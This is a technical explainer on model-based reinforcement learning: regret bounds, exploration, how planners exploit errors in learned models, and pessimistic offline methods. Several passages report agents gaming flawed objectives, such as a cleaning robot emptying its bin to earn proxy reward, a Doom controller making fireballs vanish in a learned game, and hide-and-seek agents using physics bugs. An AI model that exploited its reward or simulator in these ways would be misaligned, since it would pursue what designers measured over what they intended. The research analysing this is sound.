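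The proven constants are much too large for practical use. For the simple version, the theorem bounds the regret by 20H^1.5 × L√(SAK) + 250H²S²AL², with a slightly larger L. For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 95 per cent confidence, this bound exceeds HK, the largest possible regret, until the agent has completed nearly 200 billion episodes. The bonuses are also too large. After 400,000 episodes, an average state-action pair has had 10,000 visits, but its bonus is still 18, when no value can exceed 10. An agent using the bonus exactly as published would still treat most of its environment as unexplored.

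### The least a learner can lose

Better algorithms can improve these constants, but every learner has to pay something. Domingues and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is an MDP on which its expected regret over K episodes is at least of order

√(H³SAK).

In their hard example, the agent starts in a waiting state and decides when to leave. It then chooses one of roughly S places to go and one of A actions to take there. A coin toss decides whether it earns 1 per step or nothing for the rest of the episode. Rewards start only after the last possible time to leave, so waiting does not by itself reduce the total reward. Every combination of time, place and action has a fair coin except one, where the chance of success is 0.5 + u.

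It takes of order 1/u² tosses to tell this coin from a fair one, and each episode tests only one of roughly HSA combinations. Until the agent finds the right one, it loses about Hu per episode. With H = 10, S = 100, A = 4 and u = 0.1, that loss is about 1, and testing all 4,000 combinations at 100 tosses each takes 400,000 episodes. This matches the formula, in which the average loss √(H³SA/K) equals 1 when K = H³SA = 400,000.

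In this example, the effect of an action depends on the time step, so the agent is learning H transition models. When the model is the same at every step, as it is for the cleaning robot, the bound has one fewer factor of H under the root, and the number of episodes needed falls to 40,000. That is 400,000 transitions, as many as with a simulator. Once K is large enough for the best bounds to apply, a learner that explores well needs about the same order of magnitude of transitions as one with a simulator, even though it has to reach states by itself.

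UCBVI and its successors match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, which can be large. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone et al., 2026) reports that UCBVI's regret exceeds the lower bound by a factor of log K. If we include that factor and ignore constants, reaching an average loss of 1 takes about 140 million episodes instead of 400,000.

Zamir and colleagues' algorithm, published in October 2026, is the first whose regret is of order √(H³SAK) with no logarithmic factor for large K. Its bonuses contain a logarithm that shrinks as visits accumulate. Bonuses this small can leave an estimated value slightly below the true optimum, which earlier proofs did not allow, so most of the new work goes into limiting the total effect of these underestimates. The researchers credit ChatGPT models with helping to remove a log H and a log S factor.

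"Large K" is a strong condition here because the theorem includes a second term of order H³S²A(log K)². In the running example, this term is about 6.7 billion at 400,000 episodes, when the worst possible regret is 4 million. Ignoring constants, the square-root term becomes larger only after about 7 × 10¹⁵ episodes. The hardest problems therefore need at least 400,000 episodes, but this theorem does not show that the algorithm needs only that many.

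The last policy can also be poor even when the average loss is small, because an optimistic learner may still be trying something new. Zamir and colleagues describe a standard remedy, which is to pick one of the agent's past policies at random. If the average loss was 1, the chosen policy loses at most 2 with probability at least one half. Repeating the procedure and testing the candidates can bring that probability as close to 1 as desired.

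### Learning without a model

Optimism also works for model-free methods. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Bubeck and Allen-Zhu (2018) add a bonus to each Q-learning update. Their best version has regret within a factor of √H of the best possible for model-based methods. In the example with H = 10, this means about ten times as many episodes for the same average loss. An extended analysis with the same title (2020) notes that another term in the regret bound dominates when there are few episodes. For 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that term is about 250 million even without its logarithms.

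Later model-free algorithms reach the lower bound up to logarithmic factors once K is large. Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods are statistically optimal when learning from a simulator, online or from a fixed dataset, even when data are very scarce, while standard Q-learning is suboptimal in some cases. It is not known whether any model-free method can do as well in every case and still save memory.

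A model-free agent has no model error d, so the simulation lemma does not apply to it. But when the designer changes the reward, a model-free agent has to learn new action values, whereas a model-based agent only has to plan again.

### Regret is measured by the reward supplied

These proofs all measure regret by the reward the learner receives. Azar et al. and Zamir et al. both assume the learner knows this reward from the start. No other reward appears in the theorems, so if the designer supplies a proxy, the theorems bound regret on the proxy.

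With three decisions per episode, a cleaning robot that learns well ends up emptying its bin, and its average proxy regret goes to zero. Its true regret is still 0.99 per episode, or 990 over 1,000 episodes. True regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes K, while proxy regret grows only with √K, and a better learning algorithm would not help.

Optimism makes the robot find the flaw sooner. A robot that repeats whatever has worked so far might never try emptying its bin onto the floor, and would stay tidy only because it hadn't discovered the flaw. UCBVI gives untried actions the highest possible value, so the robot will empty its bin early and learn that this lets it collect more reward.

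### Exploring before the reward is settled

Designers often find such flaws only after watching the agent, and then revise the reward. Learning from scratch after each revision wastes data, so *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) splits the task into two phases. The agent first explores without any reward. It then receives one reward after another and has to find a good policy for each from the data it already has.

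To explore, the algorithm defines a separate reward for each state and time step, which is 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm on each reward to find policies that reach the state. It then collects data by repeatedly picking one of these policies at random, following it, and taking a random action on reaching the target state. It estimates the transition model by counting the transitions in this data. Planning for a new reward then requires computation but no more data.

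Some states are so hard to reach that the agent could never collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues show that the agent can ignore a state at a given step if no policy reaches it at that step with probability above q/(2SH²), where q is the permitted loss. Each ignored pair of state and step adds at most H times this threshold, or q/(2SH), to the value of any policy. There are at most SH such pairs, so together they add at most q/2.

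The guarantee covers any number of rewards, including rewards that someone chooses after seeing earlier results or even chooses to make the agent fail. The original algorithm needs on the order of H⁵S²A/q² episodes, or 4 billion for the running example with q = 1. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that needs fewer episodes. It matches the best earlier result for arbitrary rewards and improves on it when the number of rewards is limited. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, and the formulas strictly apply only when q is small.

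| Rewards the data must serve | Episodes | Example with q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, known from the start | H³SA/q² | 400,000 |
| A moderate number, chosen independently of the data | H³SA/q² | 400,000 |
| Any rewards, chosen at any time | H³S²A/q² | 40 million |

The extra factor of S appears because the agent must estimate the whole distribution over next states rather than a few averages. For a fixed reward, errors in the separate probabilities mostly cancel out in the average value of the next state. When the reward can be anything, there will be some reward for which they do not cancel. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm for arbitrary rewards can avoid this factor.

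Strictly speaking, the last row applies to a designer who changes the reward after watching the agent, because the policies she watched came from the data and so her new reward depends on that data. A designer who writes down 50 candidate rewards before the agent starts can rely on the guarantee that requires less data.

With good data from the first phase, the robot's designer could raise the penalty for emptying the bin from 0.1 to 1 and get a new plan immediately, but the data would not help her notice that the old penalty was too small. Exploration also sends the agent to every state it can reach with reasonable probability, including any she would prefer it to avoid. In the theory, this is harmless because each episode starts afresh.

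### When a neural network replaces the table

All the data requirements above grow with the number of states, so they are of no use for the house with 60 rooms. For problems of that size, engineers usually train a neural network to predict the next state. The simulation lemma still holds, but Luo and colleagues point out that d is the largest error over all states and actions, which is hard to make small in practice or even to measure. Training only reduces the network's average error on the data the agent collected.

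Guarantees exist for some problems with too many states to list. Steier reports that on the order of f³H⁴/q² episodes are enough, regardless of the number of states, if rewards and transitions are exactly linear in f known features of the state. Steier also warns against applying such results to the features inside an ordinary deep network, because the linear relation may not hold there.

Luo and colleagues give a second version of the lemma that uses the average error. It measures the differences between distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. Let m be the model's average KL divergence from the true model on the collected data, and let p be the largest KL divergence, over all states, between the new policy and the policy that collected the data. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error in the new policy's value is at most

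√2 × (g√m + 2√p)/(1 − g)².

The p term is there because a new policy visits states where the data are thin and the network's average error is a poor guide to its actual error. The factor 1/(1 − g)² makes errors grow quickly with the effective horizon. Luo and colleagues say this is why some methods run a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time.

With g = 0.9, no value can exceed 10, and even a small change in policy can bring the bound to 10. Suppose the network makes no errors on the collected data, so that m = 0, and the policy that collected the data chose between two actions with equal probability. A new policy that takes one of them 52.5 per cent of the time has p = 0.00125, which gives a bound of 10. Planning usually changes a policy far more than this.

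## Why does a planner find the errors in its model?

Suppose the reward is correct and the only errors are in the learned transition model. Some of these errors make a policy's value too high and others too low. If the agent chose a policy at random, the errors might well cancel out. A planner instead chooses the policy with the highest value in the learned model, and that value may be high because the policy is good or because the model's errors inflate it. If the chosen policy has a lower value under the true model than one the planner rejected, the planner has exploited its model.

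### The best of many estimates

Suppose 20 policies are equally good, and the agent's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 20 is too high by an average of 1.87. With 1,000 policies the average excess is 3.24, and with a million it is 4.86.

This can make an agent give up a good policy for a worse one. Suppose the cleaning robot has used an old brush setting thousands of times, and it works 60 per cent of the time. Its owner adds 20 new settings, which all work 50 per cent of the time, and the robot tries each of them 25 times. The recorded success rates of the new settings have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the highest is on average just under 69 per cent. About nine times in ten, at least one new setting has a recorded rate above 60 per cent,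 so the robot switches to a new setting and cleans worse than before. With 2,500 tries per setting, this would almost never happen.

Backward induction takes a maximum at every step, so overestimates can build up. If two actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the larger estimate is on average 0.56 too high. The planner carries this value back to the previous step, where taking another maximum adds another 0.56. If the errors are also independent across steps, the total after ten steps is 5.6. In most problems the overestimate is smaller, because policies that share states and actions also share errors.

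### Where the data run out

The errors in a learned model also tend to be largest where the agent has little data. Suppose ten of the 20 equally good policies stay in familiar states and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the other ten reach unfamiliar states and have errors with a standard deviation of 1. More than 99 times in 100, the planner will choose a policy that reaches unfamiliar states.

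Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) saw this happen with simulated robots in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*. Their agents repeatedly collected data, fitted a neural network to predict the next state, and improved the policy inside that network. In most tasks, each cycle added 3,000 time steps of data from the real environment, here the MuJoCo physics simulator. With a single network on Swimmer, a simple swimming robot, each round of policy improvement raised the predicted return but lowered the real return.

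The usual precautions against overfitting did not solve the problem. Engineers normally test a network on data held back from training, but those data come from the same states as the training data, so the test does not measure the network's errors in the states the new policy will visit. Kurutach and colleagues also tried stopping the policy's training once its predicted return stopped improving from a separate set of starting states. This was not enough either, because those predictions came from the same network, with the same errors.

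An agent that can act in the real environment corrects some of these errors. It tries the overrated policy, does badly, and so collects data where its model was wrong. Optimistic learners such as UCBVI rely on this. In one comparison, Kurutach and colleagues let the algorithm check the policy's real return to decide when to stop training in the model. This was overcautious, because the agent explored too little and its model stayed poor. An agent with a fixed dataset can't correct its model this way, and a robot may be unable to if its first attempt breaks it.

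### Errors in long simulated runs

A planner simulates a long run by feeding each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one, so an early error affects every later prediction. Suppose that at each step a model adds 1 millimetre of error to a robot's predicted position, and the robot's movements magnify the existing error by 10 per cent. After 50 steps the prediction can be off by 1.16 metres.

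*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) recorded 450 steps of a one-legged robot called Hopper and replayed the same actions 1,000 times in a learned model. The simulated runs spread further apart until the hopping motion was hard to recognise.

One method starts each simulated run from a state the agent has actually visited and stops after a few steps. Experiments on Hopper compared several run lengths.

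| Length of simulated runs | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 step at first, rising to 15 | Best performance |
| 1 step throughout | Kept much of the benefit |
| 200 steps | Model still accurate enough, but worse than shorter runs |
| 500 steps | Too inaccurate for effective learning |

Their theory explains why a moderate length can be best. Short runs start from states that the old policy visited, which may not be the states the new policy would reach. Longer runs reduce this problem but rely more on the model. Let the policy change be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the old and new policies' action probabilities. According to their bound on the error in the new policy's return, it pays to extend a run from k steps to k + 1 as long as

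g^k × policy change > model error,

where the model error is an average over the states the new policy visits. With g = 0.99, a policy change of 0.1 and a model error of 0.05, the best length is 69 steps. If the model error is 0.09, it is 11 steps, and if the error exceeds 0.1, the agent should not use the model at all.

A more cautious version of the bound assumes that the model error grows by twice the policy change. Under this assumption, simulation never helps. Janner and colleagues measured slower growth, especially when the model had plenty of training data.

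Janner and colleagues checked for model exploitation and, to their surprise, did not find it. On Hopper, the trained policy's returns in the model closely tracked its returns in the real environment, and across all their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. So a planner doesn't always exploit a learned model. However, they used several networks instead of one, which also protects against exploitation, so their short runs in the model may not be the only reason they found none.

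### Training inside a learned video game

The best-known case of exploitation involves much longer runs. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. The agent must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

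They built the agent in four stages:

1. They recorded 10,000 games played at random.
2. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. They trained another network to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die.
4. They trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the game that the second network generated.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The random games presumably contained few examples of such movements, so the network had little basis for predicting their effects. The controller also received the network's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine.

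To make the learned game harder to exploit, they raised its temperature, which controls how randomly the network picks among possible next frames. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
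| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scores 210. Picking the controller with the highest learned score would have meant picking the worst of the five in the real game. The best controller in the real game ranked only fourth in the learned game.

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fired whatever the agent did, so almost every policy got a top score and the controller had nothing to learn from. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation, because the controller there had to find particular movements that the model handled wrongly.

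Ha and Schmidhuber treat temperature, which controls the randomness in the learned model, as a setting to tune. More randomness made exploiting the model's errors less reliable, but too much made the game too hard to learn. Only the real-game scores in the table show that 1.15 is the best temperature, and a designer may not be able to collect such scores safely.

### Why a more accurate model can give a worse policy

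Making the model more accurate may not prevent this, because engineers train a model to predict well on average over its data, while a policy may depend on a few predictions at critical moments. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and measured it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged robot called Half Cheetah run.

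They trained 1,000 models for the pole and 2,400 for the robot. They scored each model by its likelihood, the probability it assigned to the next states in a test dataset, and measured the reward a planner earned with it. On test data from expert runs, the planner tended to earn more with higher-likelihood models. On data covering the whole range of states, there was no clear trend.

They then deliberately damaged a good model. The planner had earned 176 on the pole task with this model, close to the 179 or more of expert runs. They adjusted only the network's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, searching for changes that reduced the reward without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions hardly changed except around the 25th step, where a small error in the model upset the plan.

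This shows that a model that works and one that doesn't can have similar likelihood scores. It doesn't show how often harmful models occur, because ordinary training doesn't search for them.

A survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports that a model's predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions chosen using it. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) adds that this mismatch is often tolerable when the agent has a single fixed task, because the agent may only need a model that fits the states it visits. If the environment changes, the agent has to use the model in other states, and the errors there start to matter.

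### Errors in handwritten simulators

Agents also find errors in simulators that engineers write by hand. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. One describes a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020), in which two teams of agents played in a simulated room with boxes, ramps and walls. The designers wanted the hiders to stay out of sight and the seekers to find them, and rewarded each team for doing so.

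The hiders learned to build shelters and lock the ramps in place so that the seekers could not climb over the walls. The seekers then learned to move a box next to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were on the ground. The hiders then found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

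The agents lost nothing by using these tricks because they never had to act in a real room. A physical robot with the same policy would sit on its box without moving. Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent is bound only by the rules its environment enforces, whereas a human player would also respect unwritten rules.

These experiments are old and used small networks. Ha and Schmidhuber's learned game had about 6 million parameters. Researchers have since trained policies inside far more capable learned models, such as the Dreamer series, whose latest versions came out in 2025. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) notes that developers judge such models by their predictions or by how well the agent performs its task. Neither measure directly tests whether the model ranks policies correctly.

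### Reversed rankings

That paper calls two transition models exploitable, for a given reward and set of policies, if the set contains two policies, A and B, such that A has the higher value in one model and B has the higher value in the other.

Suppose the cleaning robot's learned model has the correct success rate for cleaning but gives a dirty room a 5 per cent chance of becoming clean while the robot waits. A faulty dirt sensor could cause this error. The model error d is 0.05. The table gives the values of three policies under the true reward, starting from a dirty room with discount factor 0.9.

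| Policy | Value in the true model | Value in the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Restless: always cleans a dirty room, but empties the bin in a clean one 90 per cent of the time | 5.23 | 5.23 |
| Idle: cleans a dirty room only 10 per cent of the time, and always waits in a clean one | 4.97 | 6.09 |
| Tidy | 9.89 | 9.89 |

The restless policy is better than the idle one in the true model, but the learned model ranks them the other way round, so the models are exploitable. A planner that can choose the tidy policy will choose it in either model and so lose nothing. The models are still exploitable because the definition requires only that some two policies in the set are ranked in opposite orders, whether or not this affects the planner's choice.

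Some errors cause no reversals. If the robot's model differs from the true one only in having a success rate of 0.8 instead of 0.9, both models rank all policies in the same order. Let x be the probability that a policy cleans a dirty room and y the probability that it waits in a clean one. From a dirty room, the policy's value rises with x/(1 − 0.9y) whatever the success rate, so the success rate cannot affect the ranking. The paper calls such models equivalent.

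### Why reversals are hard to avoid

The main theorem is that reversals always occur under three conditions:

- The two models are not equivalent.
- In each model, some policies are better than others.
- The set of policies contains an open subset, meaning that it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. In each model, the gradient of the value is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises the value fastest. If the two models' gradients point in different directions, some small change raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other. The policies before and after that change form a reversed pair.

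For example, suppose a robot chooses each of its two actions with probability 0.50 in both rooms. Its owner raises the probability of cleaning a dirty room to 0.51 and lowers the probability of waiting in a clean one to 0.4885. This increases the true value by 0.003 but reduces the value in the model with the faulty sensor by 0.002.

Reversals could fail to appear only if the two gradients pointed the same way throughout the open subset. The rest of the proof shows that the models would then have to be equivalent:

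1. The value of a policy is the solution of a set of linear equations, which makes it a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. If two such functions have parallel gradients in a small region, they have parallel gradients everywhere.
2. Now take any two policies with equal values in one model. There is a path of policies between them along which that value stays constant.
3. Since the gradients are parallel, the value in the other model also stays constant along the path. Each value in one model therefore corresponds to exactly one value in the other.
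4. Because the gradients point the same way, a higher value in one model always means a higher value in the other, so the rankings are identical.

The theorem applies to good policies as well as to bad ones like those of the restless and idle robots. It covers the set of all policies whose value is within some small distance of the best, and the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, because both sets contain open subsets.

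### Finite sets of policies

A finite set contains no open subset, so limiting the planner to a list of policies might seem to be a way out. For errors in the reward it partly is. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that for nearly any finite set of policies and any reward, there is a different reward that is not equivalent to the first and yet never reverses its ranking. (It may, for example, treat two policies as tied where the other reward prefers one.)

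*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that no such guarantee holds for transition models. Its counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns 1 at every step in both states, and another never earns anything. The third earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so its value is always between those of the other two. Every transition model therefore ranks the policies in the same order, so no two models can rank them differently, with or without a reversal.

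The counterexample breaks the guarantee without showing exploitation, because every model in it is safe, however inaccurate. On other finite sets of policies, the simulation lemma gives some protection, since the learned model must rank two policies correctly if their true values differ by more than twice the lemma's bound. But a long list of policies will usually include some with almost equal values. The paper does not determine which finite sets allow a safe model that is not equivalent to the true one.

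### How large can a reversal be?

One objection to the theorem is that most reversals are too small to matter, since few designers would care about a difference of 0.003. The paper therefore adds a tolerance, w, and counts a reversal only if the difference exceeds w under each model.

The simulation lemma limits how large a reversal can be. Let B be the lemma's tight bound on the difference between a policy's values in the two models. Suppose policy A's value exceeds policy B′'s by more than w in the true model, while B′'s exceeds A's by more than w in the learned model. These two margins sum to more than 2w. Their sum also equals the amount by which A's value is lower in the learned model plus the amount by which B′'s is higher there, and each amount is at most B. So a reversal of this size is impossible if B is at most w.

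For rewards between 0 and 1, solving B = w for the effective horizon gives the safe horizon,

(1 + w + √((1 − w)² + 4w/d))/2.

If the effective horizon is at most this long, no set of policies contains a reversal larger than w. With w = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√d.

| Model error d | Safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon for a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return |
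|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

With a fixed tolerance of 1, planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model 100 times as accurate. Sampling errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so this takes about 10,000 times as much data. The last column allows larger model errors because its tolerance grows with the horizon, since a loss of 1 matters less when the agent can earn 1,000 than when it can earn 10.

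No better formula is possible without further assumptions. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a state where it earns nothing forever. One of its two actions is safe and the other has a 1 per cent chance of making it fall, but the learned model swaps them. With an effective horizon of 11, always taking the safe action is worth 11 and always taking the risky one is worth 10. The model therefore overestimates the value of always taking the risky action by 1 and underestimates the value of always taking the safe one by the same amount. Both errors would be larger with a longer horizon.

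With a tolerance of 1, the planner can still lose more than 1. If the learned model rates two policies almost equally, picking the worse one does not count as a reversal of size 1 under this definition, even if the true difference is larger than 1. Within the safe horizon, the simulation lemma limits the planner's loss to 2w, twice the tolerance, so a designer who can accept a loss of at most 1 should set the tolerance at 0.5. With d = 0.01, the safe horizon is then about 7.8.

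For the robot with the faulty sensor, d = 0.05 and the effective horizon is 10, but the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is only 5.5. The formula therefore gives no guarantee, although the planner chooses the best policy. Like the simulation lemma, the formula accounts for the worst possible error of a given size.

### Planning less far with less data

According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), Jiang and colleagues concluded in 2015 that an agent with little data should plan with a shorter effective horizon. They described the problem as overfitting, because the planner may find shortcuts that exist only in its model. A shorter horizon acts as regularisation, a standard way to keep a learning system from fitting noise. The 2026 paper presents the safe horizon as support for this advice.

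However, the two results cover different situations. The safe horizon applies when both models use the task's discount factor. An agent that follows the earlier advice plans with a lower discount factor than the task's, which introduces another error. If the task has an effective horizon of 100 and the agent plans with one of 11, the agent weights a reward 50 steps away at less than 1 per cent of its undiscounted value, while the task weights it at about 60 per cent. A short horizon protects the agent from faults in its model, but it may also make the agent miss real distant rewards.

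## Which methods guard against errors in the model?

An agent with a fixed dataset cannot collect new data to correct its model, so it has to avoid relying on the parts of the model that are uncertain. The usual approach is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly. This is the opposite of the optimism that makes online learners explore. The methods in this section guard only against errors in the transition model and take the reward as given.

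### Subtracting model error from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, turned pessimism into an algorithm with three steps:

1. Fit a transition model to the dataset.
2. For each state and action, compute an error estimate u(s,a), which should be at least the total variation distance between the learned and true next-state distributions.
3. Subtract a multiple of u(s,a) from the reward, and find the best policy in the learned model with this reduced reward.

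If u is never smaller than the error and the multiple is large enough, any policy's simulated return under the reduced reward is a lower bound on its real return.

To see why, suppose an agent follows a policy in the learned model for t steps and then switches to the real environment. With t = 0 the expected return is the policy's true value, and as t grows it approaches the value in the learned model. Delaying the switch by one step replaces a single real transition with a learned one. Adding up the effects of all these replacements gives

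learned value − true value = g × Σ n(s,a) × (average of V after the learned transition − average of V after the real one).

Here V is the policy's true value function, and n(s,a) counts the policy's visits to (s,a) in the learned model, with a visit t steps away weighted by g^t.

The agent doesn't know V, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − g), so the two averages differ by at most u(s,a)/(1 − g). Subtracting g × u(s,a)/(1 − g) from the reward at every step therefore removes at least as much as the model's error could have added.

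This also limits how much worse the chosen policy can be than any other policy. If the other policy's total penalty in the learned model is E, its penalised value is at most 2E below its true value, because the penalty removes E and the model may underrate the policy by up to E more. The chosen policy's penalised value is at least as high as the other policy's, and its true value is no lower than its own penalised value. So the chosen policy is at most 2E worse than the other one. This bound depends only on the error estimates along the other policy's path, whereas the bound from the simulation lemma alone depends on the largest error anywhere in the model. The estimates should be small for the policy that collected the data.

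In the example of the robot with the faulty dirt sensor, the model gives a dirty room a 5 per cent chance of becoming clean while the robot waits, so let u be 0.05 for waiting in the dirt and 0 elsewhere. The robot's reward also depends on whether the room ends up clean, so the multiple has to be 1/(1 − g) = 10 instead of 9, and the penalty for each wait in the dirt is 0.5.

| Policy | True value | Learned value | Learned value with penalty |
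|---|---|---|---|
| Restless | 5.23 | 5.23 | 5.23 |
| Idle | 4.97 | 6.09 | 4.06 |
| Tidy | 9.89 | 9.89 | 9.89 |

The penalty puts the restless policy back above the idle one, and no value in the last column exceeds the true one.

In practice nobody has an error estimate with this guarantee. Yu and colleagues trained several neural networks, each of which predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and used the largest predicted spread as u. They say that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they let the user choose the multiple. The predicted spread also includes randomness in the environment, so an action with a random outcome gets a penalty even if the model predicts its probabilities exactly.

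MOPO scored higher than the short-rollout method of Janner and colleagues, which has no penalty, on 11 of 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot simulations. On the twelfth, a mixture of expert and weaker runs of Hopper, MOPO scored 23.7 and the unpenalised method 56.0, on a scale where 100 is expert level. Imitating the data scored 111.9. The theorem guarantees a policy about as good as the recorded one when the error estimates along the recorded runs are small, so either at least one of its conditions failed on this dataset or the training did not find the best penalised policy.

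Another test used data recorded while policies were learning to make Half Cheetah run, but the new reward was for jumping while running. The best recorded episode would have earned 1,809 under this reward, while MOPO averaged 4,017 and the unpenalised method 2,971. On a similar task, in which a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, the best recorded episode would have earned 2,312, while MOPO averaged 2,531 and the unpenalised method 14. The penalty therefore didn't confine the agent to the behaviour in the dataset, and without the penalty the agent failed on the second task.

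### Ending the run at unfamiliar actions

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time, uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. When the uncertainty about an action exceeds the threshold, the simulated run moves to an absorbing state, which it cannot leave.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the absorbing state gives zero reward, no real state can have a lower value, so the planner cannot overestimate the value of an unfamiliar action. It can overestimate the value of a familiar one, but by no more than the simulation lemma's bound, with the threshold in place of the model error d. For a threshold of 0.01 and ten decisions, that bound is 0.45. As with MOPO, this guarantee holds only if the uncertainty estimate is never below the true error.

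Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage because it lets the agent take a few risky actions and return to familiar states. But the multiple in their theorem can make the penalty severe. With g = 0.99, the multiple is 99, so an error estimate of 0.02 subtracts 1.98 from a reward that cannot exceed 1. MOReL with a threshold of 0.05 would not penalise the same action.

### Pessimistic value iteration

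When the states fit in a table, an agent can apply pessimism inside backward induction. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse an algorithm that resembles UCBVI with the sign of the bonus reversed. With k decisions left, it does the following:

1. It estimates Q(s,a,k) from the data and the values already computed for k − 1.
2. It subtracts a penalty, which is larger for pairs of state and action with fewer records.
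3. It raises any negative result to 0 and lowers any result above k to k.
4. It records the action with the highest result in each state.

The guarantee requires that, with high probability, every penalty is at least as large as the error in the estimate from which it is subtracted. Each penalised estimate is then too low by between 0 and twice its penalty. Working back from the last step, the computed values never exceed what the recorded policy really earns. Along the optimal policy's path, the shortfalls add up to at most twice the penalties on that path. The recorded policy's loss is therefore at most

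2 × the expected sum of the penalties that the optimal policy meets in the real environment.

Actions that the optimal policy never takes do not appear in this bound, however little data there is about them. In the earlier example, a robot has an old brush setting that works 60 per cent of the time and 20 new ones that work 50 per cent of the time. Suppose it has tried the old setting 2,500 times and each new one 25 times, and the penalty after n tries is 1.5/√n. The old setting then scores 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57 on average, and each new one has 0.30 subtracted from its observed success rate. A new setting needs at least 22 successes in 25 tries to win, which happens to any of the 20 less than once in 500 times, whereas a new setting won nine times in ten without the penalty.

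Jin and colleagues use a similar example to separate two causes of loss. Pessimism removes the first, which is the agent's preference for lucky estimates, or "spurious correlation" as they call it. No algorithm can remove the second, which is uncertainty about the optimal policy itself. If one of the new settings really worked 80 per cent of the time, 25 tries would typically give it a penalised score of 0.50, so the robot would keep the old one.

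Coverage therefore matters only along the optimal policy's path. Where the data cover that path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do better, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon. A cleaning log with no bin-emptying is good enough for the true reward, since the tidy policy never empties the bin. For the proxy, whose best policy does empty it, the bound guarantees almost nothing, and a pessimistic robot would probably stay tidy because it lacks data on emptying the bin.

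The theorem also assumes that the dataset is "compliant", meaning that the recorded transitions follow the probabilities the agent will face. Whoever collects the data can use any rule for choosing actions, as long as the rule depends only on what the records contain. Suppose an owner looks at the floor and sends the robot only to rooms with dry dirt, without recording whether the dirt was dry. The recorded success rate will be too high for the average room, and more data will not correct it. The faulty dirt sensor also breaks the assumption.

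### Planning for the worst model in a set

A robust MDP replaces the single learned model with a set of models, called the uncertainty set, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) are the standard treatments. *REAL Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, 2022) describes the problem as a game in which one player picks actions to raise the return and the other picks transition probabilities to lower it.

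Backward induction needs only one change. For each state and action, it computes

Q(s,a,k) = r(s,a) + the smallest value, over all distributions p allowed for s and a, of Σ p(s') × V(s',k−1).

The method then takes the largest Q(s,a,k) in each state, as in an ordinary MDP, and the proof uses the same induction. If the set contains the true model, the computed value is a lower bound on the policy's real return, and no other policy has a higher guaranteed return over the set.

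Suppose the cleaning robot's success rate may be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. The planner uses the lowest rate, 0.7. When it optimises the true reward, it still chooses the tidy policy and computes a value of 2.583 over three decisions. At the true rate of 0.9, the policy earns 2.889.

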